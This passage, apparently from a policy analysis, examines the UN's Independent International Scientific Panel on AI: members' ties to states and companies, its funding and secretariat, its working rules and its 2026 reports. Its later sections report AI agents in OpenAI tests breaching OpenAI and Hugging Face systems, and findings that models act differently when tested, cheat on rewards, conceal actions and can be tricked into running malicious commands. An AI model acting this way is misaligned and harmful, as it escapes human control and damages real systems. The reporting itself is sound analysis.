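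In August the United States accepted a compromise whose limits partly suited it, including the ban on policy advice and the weak follow-up to the Dialogue. By February the terms were settled, and it could only accept or reject the list of proposed members. The list also gave the United States a new complaint, and Lovelace objected to the Panel "as currently constituted".

However, her main argument, that the Panel exceeded the UN's mandate, applied equally in August, when the United States let the text through despite its reservations. Any single delegation can demand a recorded vote, so the February vote shows that one government had decided to put its opposition on record, not that support elsewhere had collapsed.

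The resolution leaves open whether the Assembly can alter the Secretary-General's list. In practice, governments voted on all 40 names together, so a government that objected to one person could not vote on that person separately. The Assembly could handle the next list differently, but this vote is the only precedent, and it favours treating the list as a package.

### Ukraine and the member from Sberbank

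Ukraine supported the creation of the Panel and joined the EU's statement, but abstained because of "serious reservations" about Andrei Neznamov, whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, and that these links raised a potential conflict of interest.

The official biography largely supports the description. Neznamov is managing director of "Human-Centric AI" at Sberbank, so he heads one area of work, not the bank. He also chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics. These links are real, even though Ukraine, which has been fighting a Russian invasion since 2022, would have had reason to oppose almost any Russian nominee. A senior employee of a state-owned bank could face serious consequences for signing a finding that embarrassed his government.

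It is hard to decide which state ties should disqualify a member, because Neznamov is not the only one who has them. Yutaka Matsuo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Qinghua Lu works for Australia's national science agency, Leslie Teo works for Singapore's national AI programme, and Jian Wang directs Zhejiang Lab, a public research organisation in China. A ban on anyone a government pays or appoints would exclude all of them, and could also exclude professors at public universities. A member's freedom to contradict their government in public matters more, but it varies greatly between countries and cannot be judged from a job title.

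The resolution makes no such judgement. It excludes employees of the UN but not of governments or state-owned companies, so Neznamov has to disclose his posts, but they do not disqualify him. In *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, Guterres described all the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution". He was describing the capacity in which they serve, and the phrase does not accurately describe their jobs.

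### Members from large technology companies

Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that governments widely agreed on the need to protect the Panel from large technology companies, even while they argued over its independence from states. Yet four of the 40 members have their main posts at such companies in the United States:

- Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind.
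- Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya.
- Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, where he works on the alignment and democratic governance of advanced AI.
- Silvio Savarese is the chief scientist of the software company Salesforce and also a professor at Stanford University.

None of them is American. They count toward the nationality cap under France, Ethiopia, Germany and Italy, so the cap does not limit the presence of American companies.

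Abebe Tadesse's laboratory works with governments and non-profits on social problems, while Savarese helps to direct research at a company that sells AI agents, one of the technologies the Panel has to assess. Oweke doubts that the Panel can be shielded from industry, and notes that employees of some of these companies have accused their employers, though not the four members, of suppressing unfavourable research.

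There is a sound argument for including people from industry, because companies build the most advanced systems and a panel without anyone who has worked on them could misread the evidence or miss how quickly practice is changing. The business group ICC made much the same point during the negotiations. But the benefit may be smaller than it appears, since confidentiality duties can stop employees from sharing the information that outsiders lack. The Panel would then get a conflict of interest along with general expertise that some independent academics could also provide.

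Others have proposed or set stricter rules. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) also proposed open nominations and a list from the Secretary-General, but recommended experts with no direct ties to industry or government. The EU is forming its own 60-member scientific panel on AI, and the European Commission's *Commission seeks experts for AI Scientific Panel* requires members to "remain independent of any AI provider". That condition would exclude the UN Panel's four company employees and perhaps some of its members with smaller AI businesses. A stricter rule is justified for the EU's panel because it alerts a regulator to emerging risks, so its members' advice could directly affect a competitor. The UN's Panel has no such power, but its findings on safety or market concentration can still affect the companies that employ its members.

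### Disclosure that the public cannot see

The resolution addresses all these conflicts by having members disclose any financial, professional or personal interests that might affect their impartiality. It does not specify who receives or judges the declarations, or whether anyone outside the UN may read them. It does require donors' voluntary contributions to the Panel to be public.

The UN's page on the members contains short biographies but no declarations of interest. The biographies show that Nickel works for Meta, but not whether any member owns shares in an AI company, advises one for a fee or depends on one for research grants. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, found no declarations in the Panel's first publication either. (Dignum served on the Advisory Body.) They stress that this is not evidence that anyone has captured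 the Panel, but they want the declarations published.

International organizations handle experts' declarations of interests differently. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts individual declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses experts' interests before meetings and in reports. The IPCC keeps its authors' forms confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The European Commission (2025) calls for public declarations from experts on the EU's scientific panel on AI and allows its AI Office to dismiss those who break the rules.

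Publishing the forms would answer part of the complaint about the UN's secrecy and let journalists and other scientists look for omissions. It would do little to settle the disputes over Neznamov and the four company employees, because their employers are already public knowledge. In those cases, what members do after disclosure matters more. They could, for instance, supply information about their own employer's systems but let others draft any judgement of those systems.

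The resolution contains no such rule. Oweke points out that governments left the Panel to write its own procedures, whereas the member governments of the IPCC and IPBES set those bodies' conflict-of-interest policies. When Bengio explained the Panel's methods in his opening statement to the Assembly in June, he said that members had ranked and chosen the working groups that best suited their expertise. He mentioned no check for conflicts. Choosing by expertise can make conflicts more likely, since the member who knows most about a technology may also work for a company that sells it.

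Ressa told the Assembly that 40 experts meeting together still feel the pull of governments and of a heavily industry-funded field, and added, "We felt it." She said the members had resisted that pressure, but without public declarations of interest or a published rule on stepping aside, outsiders have to take her word for it. The resolution also has no stated procedure for removing a member who hides an interest. The Assembly appointed the members and could presumably remove one, but that would put a question of scientific ethics to another vote among governments.

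## Money, secretariat and working rules

The Panel's members are unpaid, but they still need support staff, travel, interpreters and translators. In paragraph 10 of UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, governments asked the Secretary-General to arrange suitable support "within existing resources and mandates" by drawing on staff from across the UN system. In paragraph 11, they encouraged states, companies, financial institutions, foundations and other donors to contribute voluntarily, for example by paying for people from developing countries to travel.

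The Panel therefore has no guaranteed income. The Advisory Body had also hoped to rely on existing staff at first, but it wanted a dedicated AI office to support the panel and a steering committee to oversee the use of resources, neither of which governments created.

| | Recommendation, September 2024 | Resolution 79/325, August 2025 | Practice by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members' pay | None | Not mentioned | None |
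| Money | Existing resources first, with no budget | Existing resources and voluntary contributions | Three governments and one private fund, with no published amounts |
| Staff | A new AI office and people from UN agencies | People from across the UN system | 21 named people from seven UN bodies |
| Oversight of resources | A steering committee | Not assigned | No published arrangement |
| Working rules | Not specified | Left to the Panel | Partly described in speeches and the first report |

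### No published budget

The UN has not given a budget for the Panel in the Panel's FAQ or first report. The UN summary of the meeting at which governments adopted the resolution also mentions no cost statement for the Panel, although it mentions one for a different draft, about a trade conference in Geneva. This is consistent with the United Kingdom's complaint that day about missing cost information.

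On the last page of the United Nations *Preliminary Report*, the secretariat thanks four donors for financial and in-kind contributions: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of a philanthropic group set up by the founder of eBay. It says the Panel could not have done its work without them. It does not say who gave what.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, Spain offered to host their first in-person meeting, according to the UN summary. The members met in Madrid for three days in April. The UN has not published the cost of that meeting or said whether Spain gave the panel any other support.

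Under paragraph 11, voluntary contributions must be "made public in the interest of full transparency". The secretariat could argue that a list of names is enough. But a contribution is more naturally the money or service than the identity of the giver, and the names alone do not show whether one donor paid for nearly everything. Tucker and colleagues, writing for Tech Policy Press, want the UN to publish the amounts and any conditions. (The outlet discloses that it has received Omidyar money itself.)

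The budget of the International Panel on Social Progress (IPSP), a small independent network of academics who assess research on social change, offers a rough comparison. IPSP's *Partnership and funding* shows a planned budget rising from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027, apparently per year. The comparison is only rough because the UN lends its AI Panel staff and services that IPSP would have to buy. Even so, €2.5 million is less than 0.1 per cent of the UN's regular budget, which exceeds $3 billion a year. Governments could easily afford a panel of this size, but they chose not to set aside any money for the AI Panel.

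### Borrowed staff in an organisation short of cash

In September 2025, the month the call for Panel candidates opened, Guterres proposed cutting the UN's regular budget for 2026 by about 15 per cent and the number of posts by nearly a fifth. With cuts on this scale, an office that lends staff to the Panel may not be able to replace them.

Late payment makes the shortage worse, since the UN cannot spend dues that governments have not paid. At the United Nations press briefing on 1 July 2026, Guterres said an accounting rule had added to the problem. If governments approved spending of $100 but paid only $80, and the UN spent all $80, the rule still required the UN to return the "unspent" $20, which it had never received. On 30 June, the Assembly agreed to try returning unspent funds only when the UN has the cash.

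That should make sudden cuts less likely, but it brings in no new money and does not change the terms of paragraph 10. The Panel still has to ask for help with basic costs. Bengio told the Assembly in June that the Madrid meeting had been vital to the report, and asked governments to keep funding such meetings.

A lack of money may also have limited translation. In July, the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* offered the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. The rush to publish could explain this equally well. An official who reads only Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish could learn the main conclusions but could not check the evidence for them.

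### Who runs the secretariat

According to the United Nations FAQ, the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the secretariat under Amandeep Singh Gill, the Secretary-General's envoy for technology. Governments had not wanted this office to run the secretariat, according to Oweke.

The *Preliminary Report* lists 21 people:

- Nine, including Gill, come from the digital office. They handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications.
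- Three come from the United Nations University, the UN's research and teaching organisation, and help with editing and drafting.
- Nine are rapporteurs, a title the UN often gives to people who record and summarise discussions. Three come from UNESCO, two from the ITU, two from the UN human rights office, and one each from the UN's industrial development agency and its peacekeeping department.

The list does not show how much time each person spends on the Panel, so 21 names could represent far fewer than 21 full-time jobs.

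Guterres did not breach the resolution by putting the digital office in charge. Paragraph 10 leaves the arrangements to him and does not name a lead office. It mentions the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN bodies coordinate their AI work, as only one source of support. If Oweke is right about what governments intended, they did not write it into the resolution. The co-facilitators deleted the digital office's name from the draft but did not add a rule against it taking the lead.

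The outcome is partly a compromise. Staff from seven organisations needed a coordinator, and the digital office supplied none of the named editors or rapporteurs. But although governments never agreed to the central AI office that the Advisory Body wanted, they now have something close to it.

### How staff can influence part-time experts

The Panel's members all have other work. In the roughly three months before the report, they held more than 60 online meetings, and most members attended two or three a week. People this busy depend on others to prepare agendas, keep notes and combine drafts. Those who do this work can affect the report without overruling any scientist. For example, a note-taker who reduces a two-hour argument to one paragraph helps decide which objections the next draft will answer.

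Staff also know the UN's procedures, which most members do not. Oweke, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, says UN bodies competing for influence sometimes give advice based on self-serving readings of the rules. A member who is told that UN rules forbid something, such as sending a draft to outside reviewers, may have no easy way to check.

According to the UN's FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the Panel's scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The three editors from the United Nations University answer to the Panel on the content and language of what it writes, and to the university only on administrative matters. They must meet the secretariat's deadlines and share what they produce, which probably lets the digital office see drafts, though it gives the office no right to change them.

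No published rule of this kind covers the nine rapporteurs, and the *Preliminary Report* does not describe their duties. Some of their employers have a stake in the findings. UNESCO, for example, has its own recommendation on AI ethics, which the Panel might one day have to assess. The Assembly barred UN employees from membership of the Panel, but a rapporteur could influence a paragraph more than a member who missed the meeting.

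No one has produced evidence that staff altered a finding. Ressa told the Assembly in June that support staff had "clear and limited roles" and that the Panel strictly limited access to its meetings and documents. The United Kingdom then asked how members and non-members had shared the drafting. According to the United Nations transcript, the co-chairs described how members worked together but did not say what the staff wrote.

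Tucker and colleagues want a firewall between the scientists and the secretariat because the digital office has its own policy mandate. For complete separation, the Panel would have to hire its own administrators, and it has no money to do so. It would cost almost nothing to put the rapporteurs under the same rule as the editors and publish a description of their work.

### The missing rules of procedure

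The Assembly did not say how the Panel should draft or review its reports, settle disagreements or handle conflicts of interest. The resolution sets no minimum attendance or voting threshold for decisions and no method for recording dissent. Oweke attributes these gaps to "political expediency", saying that governments settled for a vague text because they could not agree on detailed principles. He expects the co-chairs and any vice-chairs to write the rules, although the resolution does not assign them that job.

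The European Union demands more of its own AI panel. *Scientific panel of independent experts* (2025), the regulation governing it, requires the panel's members to adopt rules by simple majority and review them at least every two years. The rules must cover voting and how the panel carries out its tasks. But the panel's secretariat proposes the rules and must agree to them, so officials have a veto. The UN Panel's members have more freedom, but that helps only if they write their own rules.

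The United Kingdom called for published procedures in February 2026. In June it asked whether the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI would publish its methodology, and neither co-chair answered that part of the question. When the Panel's report came out on 1 July, the menu on its website listed the report, members, a timeline, an FAQ and resources, but not rules of procedure. A week later, Tucker and colleagues were still calling for a published method.

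Bengio has worked under published rules before. The British government issued the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set out the founding principles of what became the Safety Report, months before that project's first publication. One principle is that the process should be "open and publicly known", subject to government secrecy.

Outsiders have to piece together the Panel's working rules. Its members agreed unanimously that everyone could read the drafts of all seven working groups and attend their meetings. Any member can challenge wording, add evidence or state that they cannot support a passage. In Madrid, the members also discussed what to do if one member's objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and accept or reject it. The report would record any rejection at the end, but one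 member could not stop publication. According to Bengio, nobody rejected the text.

It is less clear how much agreement a finding needs. In the report, the members describe a "broad consensus" and say that no member has to endorse every point. Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel sometimes kept to points on which "a sufficient majority" agreed. Ressa told reporters that the report was "the minimum we all agree on". If 36 members accepted a finding and four rejected it, the Panel would leave it out under Ressa's description and could include it under Bengio's. Governments need to know which standard applied, because a finding that any of the 40 members could have blocked deserves a different kind of confidence from one that needed only majority support.

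Panel members serve as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the organisation without being its employees. Each has promised not to seek or accept instructions about the work from any government, employer or other source, and UN regulations also cover their conduct and accountability. These rules do not set out how the Panel should choose between conflicting studies.

In June, the EU asked how the Panel handles conflicts of interest in practice. Ressa replied that the Panel has confidentiality arrangements and that members raise concerns with one another about undue influence, but she did not mention any rule on stepping aside.

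The members had good reason to improvise in their first months, when they had a report to write and most had never worked together. They will have less reason to do so for the full report due in May 2027. Unwritten rules are also hard to pass on to the next group of members.

### Donor influence and lack of money

Donors can influence a panel without asking it to change its text. A government might fund a brief on a subject it cares about but not one on a less welcome subject. It might also tell the Panel that next year's money is uncertain. There is no public evidence that any of the four donors has done either. Only four of the 40 members come from Germany, Japan and Spain, and neither co-chair comes from a donor country.

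The Panel's fundraising is still awkward. The digital office employs the fundraisers, which keeps most members away from donors but makes the Panel dependent on that office. In June, Bengio asked governments for money at the same session where they told the Panel what they wanted it to study.

Money from AI companies would be a greater danger, since the Panel assesses their products. Governments wanted to protect the Panel from large technology companies, but in paragraph 11 they invited the private sector to help pay for it, without excluding AI developers. Guterres (2026), in *Call for a Global Fund on artificial intelligence*, also urged industry to contribute to the Panel's work, though he may have meant data or expertise as well as money. No technology company was among the donors named in July.

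A shortage of money can bias the work too. Ressa said members had spent far more time on the report than they had expected. Scientists whose employers give them research assistants and time for the work can manage this more easily than those with a full teaching load at a poorly funded university. If the Panel cannot pay for research help, members from companies and rich universities are likely to do more of the drafting, which would make the drafting less geographically balanced than the membership. The Panel would also find it harder to organise outside review and would rely more on borrowed UN staff.

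For now, underfunding looks like a more serious problem than donor influence, partly because it makes that influence stronger. A panel with four donors cannot easily risk offending one of them. Money from the regular budget would protect the Panel better, but the Assembly would have to approve it while cutting other spending, and the United States, the largest contributor, voted against appointing the Panel's members in February.

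Tucker and colleagues suggest a pooled fund, in which donors cannot earmark their money for a particular report. The UN could also limit any one donor's share and refuse money from companies that develop AI. A pooled fund might attract less money, though, because governments often like to point to something specific they paid for, as Spain can with the Madrid meeting.

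## The Panel's first reports in 2026

The Panel's website lists two publications: the *Preliminary Report* of 1 July 2026 and a thematic brief on AI agents, dated 21 September. The report covers nearly all of the Panel's subject in 46 pages, while the brief focuses on a single security incident. The members produced both quickly, and some parts are visibly rushed.

### Four months to a preliminary report

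A photograph published by the Council on Foreign Relations shows Guterres at the members' first meeting, in New York on 3 March. The members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio has won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, and Ressa won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize. Their fame probably brought the panel of 40 specialists more press coverage than it would otherwise have received.

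The members then had four months to produce something for the Global Dialogue in Geneva. They divided into seven working groups, each with a volunteer facilitator who kept the schedule, circulated drafts and raised problems at the full Panel's weekly meeting. Facilitators had no extra say over the content. Ressa told reporters at the United Nations that the writing took "about a month and a half" and that the figures ran through May.

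Bengio told the Assembly in June that the members had known from the start that they lacked the time to write a comprehensive report, so they replaced the annual report the UN had announced with a preliminary assessment. Calling it preliminary was fair, and it let the Panel meet its deadline without claiming to have fully carried out its mandate.

In the United Nations text, the report's account of how the members worked describes their meetings but no review by outside scientists. The members call the report a foundation for "wider consultation with external experts", and Bengio told the Assembly that the Panel might set up a way to consult them. In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) press release of 1 July, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN technology envoy, called the findings on AI's uneven benefits "independently verified", although the Panel has described only its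 own members reading each other's drafts.

An outside reader might have caught some mistakes:

- In the executive summary, automated laboratories have increased "the speed of materials discovery" more than tenfold. In the main text, the tenfold gain is in the amount of data they produce, and a laboratory can collect ten times the data without finding useful materials ten times as fast.
- The summary describes over 60 per cent of jobs in 2018 as new since 1945. The main text limits this claim to the United States and counts from 1940.
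- The economics chapter gives a median forecast of 1.2 per cent a year by 2030 for AI's contribution to American productivity. A footnote gives the same 1.2 per cent as the growth of productivity overall, which would make AI's share smaller.

None of this overturns a main conclusion. But two of the three mistakes are in the executive summary, the most widely translated part.

### Seven domains and the main findings

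The report has a chapter on each working group's domain, and an earlier chapter draws the most important findings together.

| Domain | An example from the report |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | Leading AI companies' yearly revenue rose from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026 |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI-enabled platforms track food security in more than 90 countries |
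| Economic implications | Output could rise tenfold while wages fall sharply, in one forecast of full automation |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers tricked AI coding agents into running malicious commands in up to 84 per cent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over one year |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
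| Management, governance and reliability | Evaluators need to test a whole system, including its tools and users, as well as the model |

The members' first major finding is that AI is improving faster than anyone can measure or govern it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, the best score rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, it rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. Once every leading model scores close to 100 per cent on a test, researchers can no longer use it to tell which is better. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, and may then behave differently. Companies design most of the safety tests for their own products and choose most of the results that governments see.

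The report also documents how few organisations build the technology. In 2025, US institutions produced 59 notable AI models, Chinese institutions 35 and institutions elsewhere 13. Private companies produced 91 per cent of them. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China has 15 per cent. The members conclude that access to AI differs from influence over it, because a country that relies on a foreign model may be unable to inspect it or adapt it fully, and can lose access to it if the supplier withdraws service.

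Open-weight models, which anyone can download, solve part of that problem. Sensitive data can stay in the country, and the developer cannot switch the model off. For the same reason, the developer cannot stop a criminal from removing the model's safeguards. The members explain this trade-off clearly and without taking a side, as a non-prescriptive assessment should.

The Panel's broad membership is clearest in its material on languages. People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test models for only a small fraction of them. The members estimate that over 1,000 languages already have the data and digital foundations for inclusion. Tigrinya has 7 to 9 million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, and the members describe machine translation from it that turned smallpox into syphilis and intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

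The members find that AI helps most where people and institutions are ready for it. AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that can cause blindness, and patients benefited because an existing care network gave them follow-up treatment. In a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye, an ordinary chatbot improved performance in mathematics practice by 48 per cent, and a tutoring system that gave hints instead of answers improved it by 127 per cent. When later tested without help, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had AI, but the tutoring system greatly reduced that harm.

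The evidence on jobs is less clear. Employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI has fallen by roughly 15 per cent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members take this difference as evidence that institutions influence how AI affects work. That may be true, but some of the difference could come from comparing different groups, because the American figure covers only young workers in exposed occupations and the report does not limit the Danish figure in the same way.

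### How the report handles doubt

Unlike IPBES authors, the Panel's members do not rate their confidence in each finding. They use ordinary words such as "may", "likely" and "reportedly", so a reader often has to check the references to learn whether a claim comes from one experiment or a large body of research. The members write in one place that 99 per cent of deepfake videos target women and girls, but elsewhere they make a similar claim about pornographic deepfakes only. To rate their confidence, they would have had to decide which claim the evidence supported.

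They are more careful in a section on gaps, which names seven areas where they cannot yet draw confident conclusions:

- whether productivity gains on single tasks will add up across an economy
- how AI will change the labour market
- how far AI raises the danger of biological and chemical attacks by private groups
- AI's demands on energy, water and minerals
- the effects of its global supply chain
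- whether governance instruments work
- how individual use of AI affects culture and society over time

According to the economics chapter, forecasts of AI's effect on productivity and output vary enormously, mainly because experts disagree about how economies will absorb AI. They disagree much less about whether AI will advance.

The report is weaker on AI's future capabilities. Bengio told reporters that the report "really hammers" the uncertainty about them, and described scenarios ranging from an early plateau to rapid acceleration as AI systems design their successors. The report mentions that shortages of energy and data could hamper progress, but its outline of possible trajectories covers a narrower range than Bengio described. The outline goes from early agents in the short term to self-improving ones in the long term, without dates, probabilities or a scenario in which progress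 stops.

In June, the EU asked how the report would reflect genuine scientific disagreement. The members dealt with much of it by leaving out claims on which they could not reach consensus. Ressa told the United Nations General Assembly that the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". But disputed claims about AI's benefits could have been left out too, so the report could also understate the reasons for optimism. Readers cannot judge whether it does, because the members did not list the claims they left out.

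### The report at the Geneva Dialogue

The UN expected more than 30 of the 40 members to attend the Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, enough for delegates to question specialists directly as well as hear the co-chairs. Mila reports that the co-chairs described the report as a common baseline for all governments, including those of countries that do not develop AI. Guterres went further, saying "do not wait" at the launch.

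The co-chairs may have led people to expect too much of the Dialogue. Ressa told reporters that "the prescribing happens next week in Geneva", and Bengio said that the Dialogue had a mandate to find convergence on policy. But under resolution 79/325, governments could discuss the report in Geneva without agreeing on anything.

At the Assembly in June, governments had explained what they needed, and the report meets some of those requests better than others. The G77 asked how to pay for AI infrastructure, share technology and overcome barriers from intellectual property. The members suggest joint doctoral programmes, discounted access to models and credits for computing power, and write that a global AI fund proposed by Guterres "may help". They say much less about intellectual property. Brazil expected evidence-based recommendations, which the Panel's mandate rules out. The Arab Group insisted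 on each state's sovereign right to set its own AI policy, and a report without prescriptions fits easily with that position.

The EU asked how the Panel would find evidence from countries where data are scarce. The members mostly confirmed the problem, acknowledging that research on AI's effects comes largely from rich countries, large companies and formal employment. They warned that policies based on this research may not suit the places where two thirds of the world's workers live.

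At the end of the report, the members promise to take account of the Dialogue's outcomes and write that the Panel "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Welcoming suggestions is sensible, but a government could quote these words to argue that the Panel had agreed to take instructions.

### The September brief on AI agents

In the report, the members planned briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and governance instruments. Their first brief instead covered an incident between May and July 2026, when AI agents in cybersecurity training and tests at OpenAI compromised parts of that company's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal with little supervision, and no person directed the individual steps in this incident.

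OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were responsible, five days after Hugging Face reported the intrusion, according to a timeline in *'Warning shots' for AI* by 80,000 Hours, which campaigns on AI risk. The known damage was limited. Hugging Face disclosed access to several credentials and some internal datasets but had found no evidence of changes to its public models, Scientific American reported. An expert interviewed by the magazine still called the incident an inflection point, because models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. The incident prompted questions in the US Congress, an industry pledge and disclosures by two other laboratories.

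The Panel, which has members in every region, added a scientific assessment, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. It drew on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI. According to the summary on the assessment's page, the Panel found that greater capability can help a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with what people intend, to find loopholes and conceal its actions. The Panel also explained how training can produce such goals, for instance when it rewards a system for scoring well and the system learns to cheat.

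The members defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. They did not estimate how likely a severe case is or when one might happen. They concluded that stopping the agents this time does not show that people will be able to control more capable ones. Bengio said that three conditions for losing control had occurred together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

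The incident also has a more ordinary explanation, which is poor security. In its press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives overlooked cybersecurity practices as the immediate lesson and the effects of current training methods as the graver concern. The two explanations are compatible, but they lead to different policies. Isolating tests better would address poor security, but it would not change how developers train agents, and it might fail against agents that could plan around it.

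The members also found that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. They reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and presented them as options. Presenting options is close to the conditional advice the mandate allows.

The Panel released the brief as an "advance unedited version" and promised to post updates at the same address, with earlier versions listed. That let it publish two months after OpenAI's disclosure, on the day world leaders began gathering in New York for the Assembly's high-level week. Officials may, however, quote wording that later changes. The Panel does not mention any outside scientific review of the brief in its press release or on the web page.

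In substance, the brief revives the ad hoc report that the Advisory Body recommended in 2024 for new risks and significant gaps in governance. It deals with both and responds to a specific event. It also shows one way the Panel could respond between annual reports, which the EU had asked about in June. But one brief does not establish a reliable warning system. The incident was already public, and it concerned a field in which several members are experts.

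Publicity can easily make a finding look like a recommendation. A UN News article, republished by Global Issues as *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), presents the Panel as demanding action, although the brief contains no recommendations. The press release gave the writers some reason to do so, because it quotes Panel member Qinghua Lu as saying that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". A government that wanted to accuse the Panel of exceeding its mandate could use that quotation without reading the brief.

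### Press coverage and the comparison with climate science

News coverage of the July report differed in emphasis. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* gave benefits and dangers similar weight. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, led with the lack of any scientific guarantee that AI will remain under human control. UN News' *'The science is here'* listed medical advances among its key findings but gave more space to warnings.

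The co-chairs encouraged the more pessimistic version. The members had promised a balanced analysis, and Ressa spoke of real opportunities, but her three main points at the launch were that progress is not slowing, power is concentrating and control is not guaranteed. These points fairly summarize important findings, but they leave out the evidence on health, education and farming, which many developing countries had especially wanted.

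At the launch, Amélie Bottollier-Depois of the news agency AFP challenged the Panel's refusal to recommend policies. She argued that climate scientists had spent years explaining the problem with little effect, and that many later began telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries and pointed out that scientists can still advocate policies outside the Panel.

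His distinction is sound, but the members did not always follow it. They write in the report that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies develop safer systems, and they call a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular dialogue between governments, scientists and AI developers. A panel inside the UN should be especially careful about recommending a larger role for the UN, but the members did not compare that option with the alternatives in any detail.

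While Tucker and colleagues concentrated on the Panel's independence, another critic, Eryk Salvaggio, objected to how the members describe AI itself.

### The definition of AI and the people who build it

In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) argues that the report's definition of AI systems leaves out the people who design them. The Panel defines AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act" and infer from inputs how to produce outputs. It adds that modern systems "learn from experience represented by data".

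Salvaggio traces the wording of the Panel's definition of AI through earlier definitions. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives" and as "designed to operate" with some autonomy. It dropped both phrases in 2023. The EU's AI Act restored the idea of design in 2024 but not the human objectives. The Panel's definition mentions neither. Salvaggio thinks this makes AI look like an independent actor, and that governments that adopt the language may overlook the companies responsible for AI.

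He is right about the definition. It does not mention designers or explain where a system's objectives come from. The next sentence refers to "human cultural traces" such as texts and images, but there people are the source of the data, not the builders of the system.

Some later passages have the same fault. The members write that chatbots "have developed sycophancy", meaning exaggerated flattery, "to prolong interactions and create emotional attachment". This gives the software a motive and leaves out the companies that train it and decide what to reward. The September press release similarly says that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" without naming who overlooked them.

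The rest of the report does not support the charge that the Panel erases human responsibility. The section on the few companies that build advanced AI attributes decisions about training data, safeguards and release to them. The members complain that assurance of safety depends largely on developers' goodwill. They call AI persuasion "engineered, not inevitable" and trace it to choices in development and deployment. Salvaggio quotes their finding that such choices are the main drivers of harm, but he treats it as an exception when several other passages agree with it.

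A law can also hold developers responsible without naming them in its definition. The EU's definition does not name them, but the members note that providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to report serious incidents. Salvaggio's prediction about policy is therefore too strong.

He also sees in the definition Bengio's concern with existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity or its future. One member's influence is hard to establish in a text by 40 people. Computer scientists often describe machines as learning from experience, and the report's explanation of language models comes from an article co-written by another member, Bernhard Schölkopf.

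Salvaggio's remaining complaint is that the case studies use language models to illustrate harms and other kinds of AI to illustrate benefits. They do tend to, because the members think systems built for one task have the best-supported benefits. But the members also credit language models with gains in writing and coding, and the harms they describe include deepfakes and surveillance, which involve other technology. The members could improve the next report slightly by adding a sentence on who sets an AI system's objectives and by naming the company whenever they describe a company's decision.

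### What is due in May 2027

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI says its members plan to consult outside scientists and publish more briefs before the New York Dialogue in May 2027, where the Panel will present its first full annual report. Possible subjects include AI in courts, financial markets and space.

A yearly report cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities by itself. The members cite research in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubles every four to seven months, a three- to eightfold increase in a year. The July figures run through May 2026, so they will be about a year old just before the New York meeting. The members finished the report while the OpenAI incident was under way, and without the brief, the Panel's assessment of the incident would have had to wait until May 2027.

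An annual report is frequent enough, or even too frequent, for employment, education and languages, where evidence builds slowly and the Panel's 40 members need time to weigh it. Studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, Bengio told reporters, and publishing every month would not make them arrive sooner. Agents and cybersecurity, however, need briefs within weeks or months.

The members have also promised to update the *Preliminary Report* "progressively throughout the year". Updating its main figures every few months would take little work, because many of them come from public databases that others already maintain. That would leave the members more time before May for outside review and a proper confidence scale, both of which would have improved the July report more than extra pages.

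## Whether the Panel duplicates the International AI Safety Report

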